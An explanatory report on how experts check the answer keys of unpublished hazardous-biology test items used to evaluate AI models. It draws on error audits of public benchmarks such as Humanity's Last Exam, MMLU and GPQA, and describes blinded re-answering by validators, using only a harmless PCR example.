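# Expert checking of unpublished hazardous-biology test items for AI models

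## What is a withheld hazardous test item, and what can be wrong with it?

Before releasing a new AI model, the larger developers check how much it could help someone misuse biology. As part of this check, biologists write questions about laboratory work, the developer or an outside evaluator puts them to the model, and a person or software marks the answers. The developer publishes the scores in a document called a model report or system card, and uses them to help decide what safeguards the model needs. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, question sets that software can mark made up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

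Many of the questions are kept secret because publishing them could give people dangerous knowledge or let models learn the answers. But the readers who would normally notice mistakes in the answer key can't see secret questions, so the few experts with access have to find them.

### The parts of an item

An item is one test question or task together with everything needed to score it. The answer key, or key, is the answer recorded as correct. For free-text answers, the scorer may also need a rubric, a written list of points to look for. An item is withheld if its owner keeps the text and key from the public.

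Here is an invented and entirely harmless item:

> A researcher runs a PCR. One control tube gets every ingredient except the template, but its lane on the gel shows a band. What is the most likely cause? The keyed answer is a contaminated reagent.

PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to see. The template is the DNA to be copied. A gel sorts the copies by length, and copies of the same length show up together as a band. A tube with no template should show no band. If one appears, the textbook suspicion is that stray DNA got into the water or another reagent.

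The same question can take several formats. In single-choice format the model sees a handful of options and picks one. In multiple-response format it sees a list of statements and has to pick out every true one. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention and wrote several of the best-known private tests, favours multiple-response, with four to ten statements per item. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the scoring rule for these tests:

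Accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

N is the number of items, Sᵢ is the set of statements that the key for item i marks as true, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model picked. The bracketed term is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so there is no partial credit. A random guess is very unlikely to score, because ten statements allow 1,023 different non-empty selections. Exact matching also makes the key harder to write, because a ten-statement key requires ten correct judgements. If each had an independent 98% chance of being right (a made-up figure), all ten would be right only about 82% of the time.

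The choice of format can change what a test appears to show. OpenAI gave its o1 and o3 models a single-choice version of a virology test, and both scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better than o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, pointed out that when SecureBio ran the multiple-response version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The question sets differed slightly, but scores on the easier single-choice format had probably reached their ceiling.

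In short-answer format, the model writes a sentence or two and a grader decides whether the answer matches the key. OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a public set about mistakes in lab protocols, into this format. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) graded the answers with an AI model, known as an autograder.

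Long-form items require an extended answer and a rubric for grading it. A rubric for the PCR item might give one point for naming stray DNA, one for suggesting fresh water and a repeat run, and none to an answer that gives the missing template as the cause. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test uses roughly this kind of rubric, listing the content an answer must have and the scientific errors to watch for. When Reflection AI ran the test, three AI models decided by majority vote whether each answer was correct.

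### The private tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the test that appears most often. Its items describe a virology experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and ask what happened or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts submitted over 500 questions from their own lab experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The second version, which Reflection AI used in 2026, has 279. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have reported scores on some form of the test. Anthropic's 2025 report on the Claude 4 models describes the test as shared among the major labs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for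 AI safety.

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 text-only questions about practical lab work with pathogens that biosecurity experts identified as possible weapons. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) credits both this test and the VCT to SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It classes the VCT as a private test of "dual-use" capabilities, which are useful for good or ill, and the HPCT as "high risk". OpenAI and Reflection AI have also used the HPCT. Two related tests are the 200-question Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine lab methods, and the World-Class Biology test, which had 96 questions in its February 2026 release. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe the HPCT and these two tests as non-public and report that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several frontier labs. SecureBio also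 runs tests itself, and in April 2026 it had about a week of access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

OpenAI wrote two of its question sets with Gryphon Scientific, a firm it chose for its experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. One is a multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is left out of published papers. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* says that some answers require tracking down a paper's authors, and that others are known only to people who have tried the protocol. This makes the questions hard, but it also means hardly anyone can say whether the answer key is right. OpenAI was still reporting results on this set in its *GPT-5.5 Instant* report. The other Gryphon set consists of long-form questions with detailed rubrics, covering the stages of creating a biological threat. An OpenAI model grades the answers,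 and OpenAI adjusted both the rubric and the autograder after comparing the model's grades with those of one trusted biosecurity expert.

Anthropic's Claude 4 report describes a test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte with experience in biosecurity. Outside experts graded the answers by hand, using a separate rubric for each question. Anthropic's threshold for concern was matching or beating human experts on 27 of the 33 questions. Claude Opus 4 did so on 17, but Anthropic warned that the test had "low scoring reliability" because humans graded the answers.

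Meta tried to make its private questions less dangerous. Its experts listed lab workflows that matter for dangerous agents, then wrote the questions about milder organisms with similar properties. This lowers the hazard, and presumably more people could check the answers, but it adds the assumption that skill with the milder organisms carries over to the dangerous agents.

### Why owners keep items secret

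There are two reasons, and model reports do not always make clear which one applies.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, so the answer key and rubric are often the most sensitive parts of a test item. A question about why a procedure failed may reveal very little, while the correct answer can be exactly what a bad actor was missing. The key and rubric are also the parts that most need checking. Reflection AI faced this problem in a small trial where novices wrote laboratory plans with a model's help and an expert scored the plans. The rubric had 14 indicators of a workable plan, and its developers deliberately left out several other key indicators to keep the rubric from becoming a hazard itself.

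Contamination is a model's exposure to test items or keys, either in training or by searching the web during the test, which inflates its score. Even a harmless item can be contaminated. If the PCR item sat on a public website with its key, a model could get it right from memory. OpenAI describes its tacit-knowledge set as uncontaminated on the grounds that it built the set in-house with Gryphon and never published it, though that may or may not be enough to prevent contamination. In a statement of its practices, SecureBio says it keeps held-out sets that it shares with no outside party, adds canary strings (unique markers that make stray copies easier to find), and withholds the solutions when it runs a private test for a developer.

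Most tests are withheld for some mixture of the two reasons. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine lab work, so contamination is the obvious reason to hold it back. Both reasons clearly apply to the Gryphon sets and the Deloitte questions. The VCT falls in between: SecureBio left out a small portion of virology that it judged too hazardous, and says the remaining techniques are standard and used daily in beneficial research. Even so, an information sheet for a SecureBio project to build a test of this kind states that the test will not be open access, and reserves the right to publish only part of it or grant access case by case.

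Contamination and information hazards allow different kinds of checking. If contamination is the only worry, the owner can show the items to any biologist who promises not to post them or paste them into a chatbot, and can publish the whole set once it retires the test. An information hazard remains after the test is retired, and every extra reader adds a little risk. Reed and colleagues suggest providing redacted examples where safety is the concern and a single sample item where contamination is. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure: to the public, to trusted expert networks only, and to nobody outside the organization. An owner whose items are as harmless as the PCR item has little justification for using the strictest level.

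### What goes missing along with the readers

Publishing a test leads to a lot of quality control that nobody has to plan. Hundreds of people run the test on their own models, and when a strong model keeps "failing" the same item, somebody reads the item. Sooner or later, one of those readers has spent years on that exact technique and knows the answer key is wrong. They complain in public, others check, and the authors issue a correction. Outsiders have found wrong keys this way in published science tests that experts wrote.

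None of this can happen with a withheld item. Outsiders often cannot even tell what kind of question they are missing. Reed and colleagues found no example items in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Anthropic's 33 questions, they could not work out whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a LessWrong post, makes the same complaint about the Gryphon tacit-knowledge set, saying that nobody outside can tell exactly how hard it is without sample questions. Spotting a suspicious answer key is harder still. SecureBio noticed a few cases where AI models' answers consistently differed from its experts' keys, but it could do this only because it had the keys.

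### What can be wrong with an item

The PCR item is flawed because it does not give the length of the band. PCR uses primers, short pieces of DNA that mark where copying should start. Two primers can stick to each other and get copied, which produces a very short piece of DNA called a primer-dimer. This can happen with no template in the tube and nothing wrong with the reagents. A band as long as the intended product points to stray template, while a much shorter one points to primer-dimer. Without the length, "primer-dimer" is a defensible answer, but a model that gives it scores zero.

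Small changes to the item produce each of the faults that a checker has to look for:

- The key is wrong. Suppose the item did give the length, and the band was far too short to be the intended product. "Contaminated reagent" would then be a plain mistake.
- Information is missing. This is the item as it stands. Adding the band's length would repair it, and the key might well survive unchanged.
- There are several right answers. Suppose the item gives a full-length band and asks what the researcher should replace first. One lab would start with the water and another would throw out every reagent at once, and no extra detail about the gel would settle it.
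- The rubric is faulty. A long-form version might reward the word "contamination" and give nothing for pointing out that the band's length decides the matter. The most careful answer would then lose to a careless one.
- The item has leaked. The author once used it in a class handout, the handout went online, and a model now repeats "contaminated reagent" without working anything out.
- The item is irrelevant. Even in perfect condition, it tests something that undergraduates learn, so a correct answer tells nobody whether a model could help with a weapon.

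The term "key error" covers both a key that is wrong and a key that is only one of several defensible answers. In either case, a model can be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

These faults can push the score in either direction. A bad key usually marks down models that know the correct answer, which makes a capable model look safer than it is, while a leak raises the score and makes a model look more dangerous than it is. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and on tests this small a few items can matter a lot. When Reflection AI ran the HPCT on 13 models, the top five scored between 60% and 61%. On a 100-question test that gap is one question, so a single bad key could change which model came first.

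## How often are the answers in expert-written science tests wrong?

Nobody outside the organizations that own the withheld biology tests knows how many of their answers are wrong. Public tests are the best substitute because anyone can check them, and several groups have now checked Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). HLE has 2,500 very hard questions, 11% of them on biology and medicine and 7% on chemistry. Experts wrote the questions and other experts reviewed them, but between 18% and 29% of the answers in the life sciences and chemistry are open to dispute, depending on who counts and how.

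### How the organisers built Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety ran the project with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers. They and the question writers described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026). Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question got into the test could be a co-author of the paper.

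Before a question went to a human reviewer, it was tested on the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Authors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

These questions went to reviewers with a graduate degree in the subject. One to three reviewers suggested improvements to each question, and then organisers and reviewers chose which questions to keep. Scale AI reported that the first public release had 3,000 questions. The final public set has 2,500, and the organisers keep a private set to detect models that have memorised the public one.

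These reviewers mainly judged whether the question followed the guidelines, and none of them had to establish that the answer was right. According to the project's preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the author's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. That is very little time for a question meant to defeat the best models. The organisers acknowledged this limitation. After the release, they ran a bug bounty in which readers reported mistakes and the organisers checked each report, asking the question's author where necessary.

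### An outside audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, reported in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers (95% confidence interval ±3.7 points). Its team included experts in both fields and, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, combined human review with AI analysis.

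The keyed answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever existed, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. For a question about which items on a list adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, the keyed answer was nectar. FutureHouse found studies reporting that they eat aphids and occasionally pollen, but no good source for nectar. It conceded that a record of a snakefly drinking nectar might exist somewhere hard to search.

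These complaints differ. A chemist can settle the oganesson question at a desk, but the official answer to the snakefly question might be true, and a literature search can only show that support for it is hard to find.

The organisers replied that they had audited the questions in two rounds of 200 before the release. Students from top American universities solved every question in each round in full. When an auditor flagged an error, the auditor, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. The organisers used the first round to find and fix common faults, then drew a new sample. Their final estimate of the expert disagreement rate, the share of items for which reviewing experts reject the answer key, was 15.4% for the whole public set.

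After FutureHouse's audit, a separate peer review of biology, chemistry and health questions flagged about 18% of them. The figure rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

### Why the figures differ

The 15.4% and 18% figures could easily reflect the same underlying rate, because a random sample of 200 has a margin of about five points either way. If the rates do differ, the subject may be part of the reason, as the organisers point out that experts often disagree about health and medicine.

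The jump from 18% to 25% comes entirely from the counting rule. If three reviewers each independently object to 5% of sound questions, about 14% of those questions will get at least one objection. A one-dissenter rule therefore flags more questions as the panel grows, even if the questions are no worse. Discussion can remove false alarms. The organisers describe cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that showed the answer key was right. But discussion can also remove valid objections, because question writers with a prize or co-authorship at stake have a reason to keep arguing.

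FutureHouse's 29% is close to the one-dissenter figure, and the organisers say that FutureHouse's method was also close to the one-dissenter rule. They also say that some contributors wrote questions from their own experiments, which outsiders cannot easily check in the literature. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and a reviewer looking for a source that proves the answer would reject these unfairly. Both are reasonable defences of particular questions, but neither justifies an answer like oganesson.

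*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit conducted at the Chinese company Alibaba, applied a much stricter standard to all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its rationale separately, several AI models each attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. A question passed only if there was positive evidence that both the question and its answer were sound. The team reasoned that a bad question distorts every score, whereas discarding a good one only makes the test smaller.

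668 questions passed unchanged. For those that looked fixable, two outside teams independently proposed repairs that kept the question's original purpose, and in-house experts chose or combined them, which gave 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain", for instance because experts disagreed or nobody available had the right expertise.

| Who checked | Which questions | What counted against a question | Share |
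|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's organisers | All subjects | Agreement that it was faulty, after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry, health | Rejection after review by several experts | About 18% |
| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry, health | One dissenting expert | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Direct conflict with published research | 29% |
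| HLE-Verified team | All subjects | Failure to show that it was sound as released | 73% |

Many of the faults counted in the last row were in the rationales, which do not affect scores, so the row does not mean that 73% of HLE is wrong. The score changes give a better idea of how many questions had faults that affected scores. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points over the whole text-only set and 38.04 points on questions where the team had changed the question or the key. If its results on the other questions stayed about the same, the changed ones would make up about 26% of the set (9.95/38.04). The same division for the other models gives 24% to 29%.

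After the corrections, scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average across the models. GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43%, although its scientific ability had not improved. Models helped check the questions and suggested repairs, so a few of the new answer keys may have shifted towards the answers models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, and such a shift seems unlikely to explain gains of 30 to 40 points on the corrected questions.

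Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first stage, more than 92% were properly posed, but 38% had an invalid answer. Of the answer faults the team later repaired in this subject, 97% were plain mistakes rather than ambiguous or incomplete answers, which weakens the idea that disputes in biology are mostly differences of opinion between experts. One question described a patient who had lost all function in the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The answer key listed the site of the damage as the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem, instead of the midbrain. Physics may be worse. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a re-grading in which experts found the benchmark itself at fault in 86 of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions.

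### An older case: the virology questions in MMLU

Less difficult tests also have wrong answer keys. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) was for years the standard general-knowledge test for language models. Students collected its multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects, from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-check 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained an error. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions checked had one.

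About 30 of the virology questions had the wrong answer in the key, and about 15 were unclear. (The paper's text and its figure differ by a few questions.) Many of the wrong keys were for easy questions, such as picking out the description of a pandemic. The most likely cause is an error when software copied the answers out of a textbook. A virologist would have spotted many of the wrong keys in minutes, yet MMLU had been public for nearly four years before anyone published a systematic count, so publishing a test lets readers find errors but doesn't ensure that anyone checks for them.

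The errors also changed which model appeared best. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all 100 virology questions and came sixteenth, but it scored 93% and tied for first when only the sound questions were counted.

MMLU's overall error rate is 6.49%, but most of its virology questions are faulty, which shows that a low average can hide a bad section. The virology set is a poor guide to the error rate in a modern private test, because experts write those questions themselves instead of copying them from websites.

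### Why hard questions collect wrong answers

The people who wrote HLE's questions were far better qualified than the students who put MMLU together, yet HLE has a higher estimated error rate. The rule that models had to get a question wrong for it to be accepted probably explains much of this. A model can be marked wrong because the question is hard, or because the model is right and the answer key is wrong, and the rule lets in both kinds of question.

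Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions and 5% of the keys are wrong, so 50 questions have a wrong key and 950 are sound. Suppose also that models fail 99% of the wrong-key questions, since they would have to make the same mistake as the author to match the key, and 20% of the sound ones. The filter keeps the questions that models fail, which on average are 49.5 wrong-key questions and 190 sound ones. About 21% of these 239.5 questions have a wrong key, so filtering alone has raised the error rate about fourfold.

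In general:

θ = πc/f

Here π is the share of wrong keys at the start, c is the share of wrong-key questions that survive the filter, f is the share of all questions that survive, and θ is the share of wrong keys among the survivors. In the example, θ = 0.05 × 0.99 / 0.2395 ≈ 0.207.

Better models increase the share of bad questions in the finished test. If the models in the example failed only 5% of the sound questions, 47.5 of those would remain alongside the same 49.5 bad ones, and more than half of the test would be wrong.

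HLE kept about 13,000 questions from 70,000 attempts, or roughly 19%. If it kept nearly all the questions with wrong answer keys, a starting error rate of only 3% would have been enough to give about 15% among the kept questions. This estimate is rough because question writers could try several versions of one question and human reviewers later removed some of the bad ones, but it shows that the writers need not have been careless. The prize money may have added to the problem. A writer who had made a mistake saw that no model's answer matched the key, and the rules treated this as a sign of a good question. FutureHouse blamed the same incentive for what it called "gotcha" questions.

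Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on images. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and two teams have had people re-check the labels on 50,000 of them. The newer re-check found that 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Guo ran 66 image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, and kept the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those that could be decided, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard item a test builder would hope to find.

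As the filter tightened, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of surviving images halved. Putting Guo's figures into the formula suggests that about a fifth of the mislabelled images survived all 66 classifiers, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

Keeping only the items that a model fails does not always raise the share of wrong answers. ImageNet-A is a published set of images chosen because a classifier failed them, yet a blind check found that 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The classifier could choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which made the filter look stricter without making it better at collecting errors, and people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. In AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures written to fool models, answers were disputed less often than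 in an ordinary set. Guo offers as a possible explanation that its builders had also removed questions that annotators judged invalid. Careful human checking after the filter may well remove the extra errors, but HLE's reviewers had only five minutes per question.

Guo's experiments are on images, where a "key" is a one-word label, so the exact curve should not be applied to written questions. The nearest parallel in biology is *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), a bioengineering test by 22 research groups. Each group's experts reviewed its own questions, and a central team checked them again. After running the models, the organisers took 40 multiple-choice questions from those where models had done best and worst. Experts from other groups reviewed these without knowing how models had scored on each one, and flagged 21 for revision or removal. Because the 40 were chosen for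 their extreme scores, the result does not mean that half of the whole test is bad, but extreme scores look like a good place to start looking for faulty questions.

### What wrong keys do to a safety threshold

Suppose a developer has decided that a model scoring 70% or more on a private biology test needs stronger safeguards. The model gets 80% of the sound questions right, so it ought to set off the alarm. But 18% of the keys are wrong, and the model matches only 5% of those. Its score is:

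0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.665

The developer sees a score of 66.5%, can't tell from it that some questions are flawed, and concludes that the model is below the threshold. Even a model that answered every sound question correctly could score only 82.9% on this test, so an alarm set at 85% would never go off.

The table repeats the calculation using the error rates found in HLE and MMLU. It counts every disputed answer key as wrong, which somewhat overstates the problem.

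| Share of wrong keys | Score of a model right on 80% of sound questions | Share of sound questions a model must get right to score 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| 6.5% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| 15.4% | 68.5% | 81.8% |
| 18% | 66.5% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 61.3% | 91.7% |
| 29% | 58.3% | 96.5% |

With these assumptions the alarm stops working once about 13% of the keys are wrong. Even the lowest estimate for HLE is above that.

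The 5% in the example suits formats in which a model is unlikely to match a wrong key by accident, such as free text or the multiple-response questions described earlier. Accidental matches are common when there are only four options. Llama's virology scores on MMLU imply that it matched the key on about 30% of the faulty questions. At that rate, the model in the example would score 71% and set off the alarm, but this is hardly a reason to prefer four options, because part of that score would be credit for wrong answers. The size of the error therefore depends on the format as well as on the number of bad keys.

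Errors matter even more in small tests. If the threshold of 27 out of 33 on Anthropic's bioweapons test were a plain count of correct answers, a model could miss only six questions, and six bad rubrics could account for all of them. Comparing the model with human experts, as Anthropic did, offers some protection that a fixed percentage threshold does not, because a bad rubric can lower the experts' scores too.

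### What carries over to withheld biology tests

HLE bars any content related to weapons of mass destruction, so none of its audits covered hazardous items. Its error rates may therefore not apply to hazardous-biology tests.

There are reasons to expect fewer errors in private tests. The published description of the Virology Capabilities Test mentions no HLE-style prizes, its reviewers edited each question rather than skimming it, and its builders did not require that models fail. But the calculation above also applies to the test's web-search filter. A non-expert who finds the correct answer online will not match a wrong key, so the question looks suitably difficult and stays in. The number of such questions that remain depends on how well the expert reviewers caught wrong keys.

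The organisers' point about hands-on experience applies almost completely to the virology test and OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set. An audit like FutureHouse's would repeatedly run into the snakefly problem on these tests, because an answer key with no published support might be wrong or might be the kind of knowledge the test was meant to measure. Only someone who has done the work can tell which, so the tests' owners need a second expert to answer the item independently.

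The multiple-response format adds a risk that most HLE questions do not have. By the earlier calculation, if experts judge 98% of the statements correctly, about 18% of ten-statement keys will be wrong, the same figure as in the threshold example.

Most owners of withheld tests have not published their error rates, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table applies. A small spot check would not settle this. If an owner re-checked the answers to 50 random questions and found five wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, a range that includes the 13% at which the example alarm fails. But these tests are short. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions, and an owner with access to the right experts could check every answer.

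## What does a second expert find by answering an item without seeing the key?

The most direct way to check an answer key is to have another qualified person answer the question without seeing the key, then compare their answer with it. This is called blinded re-answering, and the person who does it is called a validator. It suits secret tests because only one or two more people need to read each item.

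Comparing the answers is easy. Deciding what a disagreement means is harder, because the validator may be the one who is wrong.

### The procedure

A thorough check has seven steps. A coordinator runs them and passes messages between the author and the validator, who never communicate directly.

1. The coordinator finds a validator who has used the technique in the item.
2. The validator sees exactly what a model would see and writes down an answer, a confidence level and the time taken.
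3. The coordinator locks the answer, then shows the validator the key and the author's reasoning.
4. The validator either admits a mistake or stands by the answer and explains what is wrong with the item.
5. The author replies to any objection, ideally with evidence such as a lab record.
6. If the two still disagree, a third expert decides, following rules that the owner fixed in advance. This is adjudication.
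7. The owner keeps the item, repairs it or drops it. A repaired item goes to a new validator, because the first one has now seen the key.

A validator from a neighbouring field could fail a good item. In its call for question writers and reviewers, SecureBio defines a difficult question as one that a trained biologist from a different field could not easily answer even after fairly serious reading. SecureBio asks contributors for at least a year of graduate-level lab research, which shows that someone can do bench work but not that they know a particular technique. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* matched each problem to an auditor from its subfield.

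The validator's confidence and time spent on the item help the coordinator decide which disagreements to look at first. A disagreement from a validator who is certain after twenty minutes deserves more attention than one from a validator who guessed after two.

### Checking the PCR item

The PCR item asks why a control tube with no template shows a band, and the keyed answer is a contaminated reagent. A validator who runs PCR every week might spend four minutes on it and answer "primer-dimer" with 60% confidence, adding that the question doesn't give the length of the band.

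The coordinator reveals the key. The validator replies that contamination would be the right answer for a full-length band, but the question omits the band's length. The author checks an old notebook and finds that the band was full length. The author and validator now agree, so no adjudication is needed. The owner adds the length, a new validator answers "contaminated reagent", and the item stays in the test with its original key.

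If the first validator had seen the key at the start, the flaw would probably have stayed in the item. "Contaminated reagent" is the textbook answer, and someone who reads it next to the question has little reason to think about band lengths.

Blind answering can also miss the flaw. If a validator had assumed a full-length band, as the author did, they would have given the keyed answer and the item would have passed. Matching answers are evidence that the key is right, but they don't show that the question is complete. The coordinator can reduce this risk by asking every validator, including those whose answers match the key, what they had to assume.

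### What else to hide from the validator

The author's name should stay hidden from the validator because biosecurity is a small field, and a junior researcher may not want to tell a well-known professor that a key is wrong. Hiding the validator's name from the author also helps, because the author then has to answer the objection without knowing who made it. This may not work in a very narrow specialty, where people can recognise a colleague's protocol from the question alone.

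Validators also shouldn't see each other's answers until they have all submitted their own. Otherwise the second may follow the first, and the owner would count one opinion twice.

Finally, the coordinator should not tell the validator how AI models did on the item. Knowing that every model failed it would hint that the key may be wrong. BioEVAL's organisers took this precaution when they re-checked their bioengineering questions.

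### How much a disagreement proves

Suppose 10 of the keys in a 100-item test are wrong, and a validator rejects a wrong key 95% of the time and makes the same mistake as the author the other 5%. The chance that a rejected key is wrong then depends on how often the validator also rejects the 90 correct keys.

A validator who gets 80% of the sound items right will, on average, reject 9.5 wrong keys and 18 sound ones, so about 35% of the rejections point to a wrong key. A validator who gets 22% of the sound items right will reject the same 9.5 wrong keys along with about 70 sound ones. Then 12% of the rejections point to a wrong key, which is barely above the 10% share of wrong keys the owner started with. The 22% is realistic, since Wallace and colleagues give it as the average expert's accuracy on the original Virology Capabilities Test.

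In general:

P(wrong key | rejection) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − a))

Here π is the share of keys that are wrong at the start, r is the chance that the validator rejects a wrong key, and a is the share of sound items that the validator gets right.

If a validator's answer matches the key, the chance that the key is wrong falls from 10% to 0.7% for the stronger validator and to 2.5% for the weaker one. A weak validator rarely reaches the recorded answer, but a match is unlikely to be luck unless the item has only a few options.

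If two validators independently give the same answer and it differs from the key, that is much stronger evidence of a wrong key than one validator's disagreement. This is because people who make mistakes tend to make different ones. Suppose each item has ten plausible wrong answers, mistakes are spread evenly over them, and each validator is right 80% of the time. If the key is right, two validators will give the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10). If the key is wrong, both will give the right answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

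| Result of the check | Chance the key is wrong, validators right 80% of the time | Chance the key is wrong, validators right 22% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One validator agrees with the key | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| One validator rejects it | 35% | 12% |
| Two reject it and give different answers | 45% | 14% |
| Two reject it and give the same answer | 95% | 16% |

The 95% figure assumes that the validators make mistakes independently, so it would be lower for two people who had learned the same mistake from the same supervisor.

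The virology test's discouraging result in the last column understates the experts' ability because of the multiple-response format. Someone who judges each of ten statements correctly 86% of the time will get all ten right only 22% of the time. The test's owner can learn far more from the same validators by comparing their answers with the key one statement at a time.

Suppose 1% of the statements have the wrong key, so about 10% of the ten-statement items contain at least one wrong key. If three such validators independently reject the same statement, the chance that its key is wrong rises from 1% to 70%. If the owner recorded only that all three had failed the item, the chance that it contains a wrong key would rise from 10% to just 17%.

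### What two validators found in GPQA

GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, went through most of this procedure. One expert in the field answered each question, the question's writer could then revise it, and a second expert answered the new version. Across all the questions collected, the experts' answers matched the key 65% of the time.

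GPQA then reviewed every validator's comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the validator admitted or described a mistake of their own after seeing the question writer's answer. This raised the agreement rate to 74%. Some validators in the remaining 26% had presumably made mistakes without realising it, so 26% is closer to an upper limit on the share of faulty questions than to an estimate of it. The figure is similar to the 25% of HLE's biology, chemistry and health questions that drew at least one dissent.

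Letting validators withdraw an objection makes the remaining ones more useful. In the earlier example, 35% of the stronger validator's rejections pointed to a wrong key. If that validator withdrew half of the mistaken rejections and a tenth of the valid ones after reading the author's reasoning, 49% of the remaining rejections would point to a wrong key.

AI developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset containing only questions that both validators got right, or that one got right and the other missed through a clear mistake. Its builders estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions have an objectively correct answer, and guessed that the true share was near the top of that range.

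Later scores support the guess. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results, the best model had reached 95.45% by September 2026. If a quarter of the keys were wrong, a model could reach that score only by reproducing most of the mistakes. It might reproduce a few, because the questions have been public for years and some mistakes are easy to predict.

One physics question still contained errors after both validators had checked it. It attributed Kraus operators to a quantum state, but these mathematical objects describe a process that acts on the state. One of its coefficients was also wrong. The first validator called their own wrong answer a careless mistake and said they liked the question. The second noticed the faulty wording and wrote a correction, but the procedure allowed only one revision, after the first validator's review, so the error remained. A physicist later pointed out that solvers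 could still reach the keyed answer.

GPQA paid its expert validators almost $100 an hour, and each validation took roughly 15 minutes, so two validations cost about $50 per question. At that rate, two blind checks of every item in the 100-question Human Pathogen Capabilities Test would cost about $5,000. Even if each check took an hour, the total would be about $20,000, which is very little for a leading AI developer. Paying experts is likely to be much easier than finding enough who know the techniques and whom the owner trusts to see the questions.

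### When reviewers check a solution instead of finding their own

An ordinary expert review can miss errors in test items. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a set of several hundred mostly unpublished mathematics problems and reports that expert mathematicians reviewed each one for correctness and ambiguity. A second review of a random sample found that about 1 in 20 problems still needed correcting.

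In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical". After the update, all the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed much the same.

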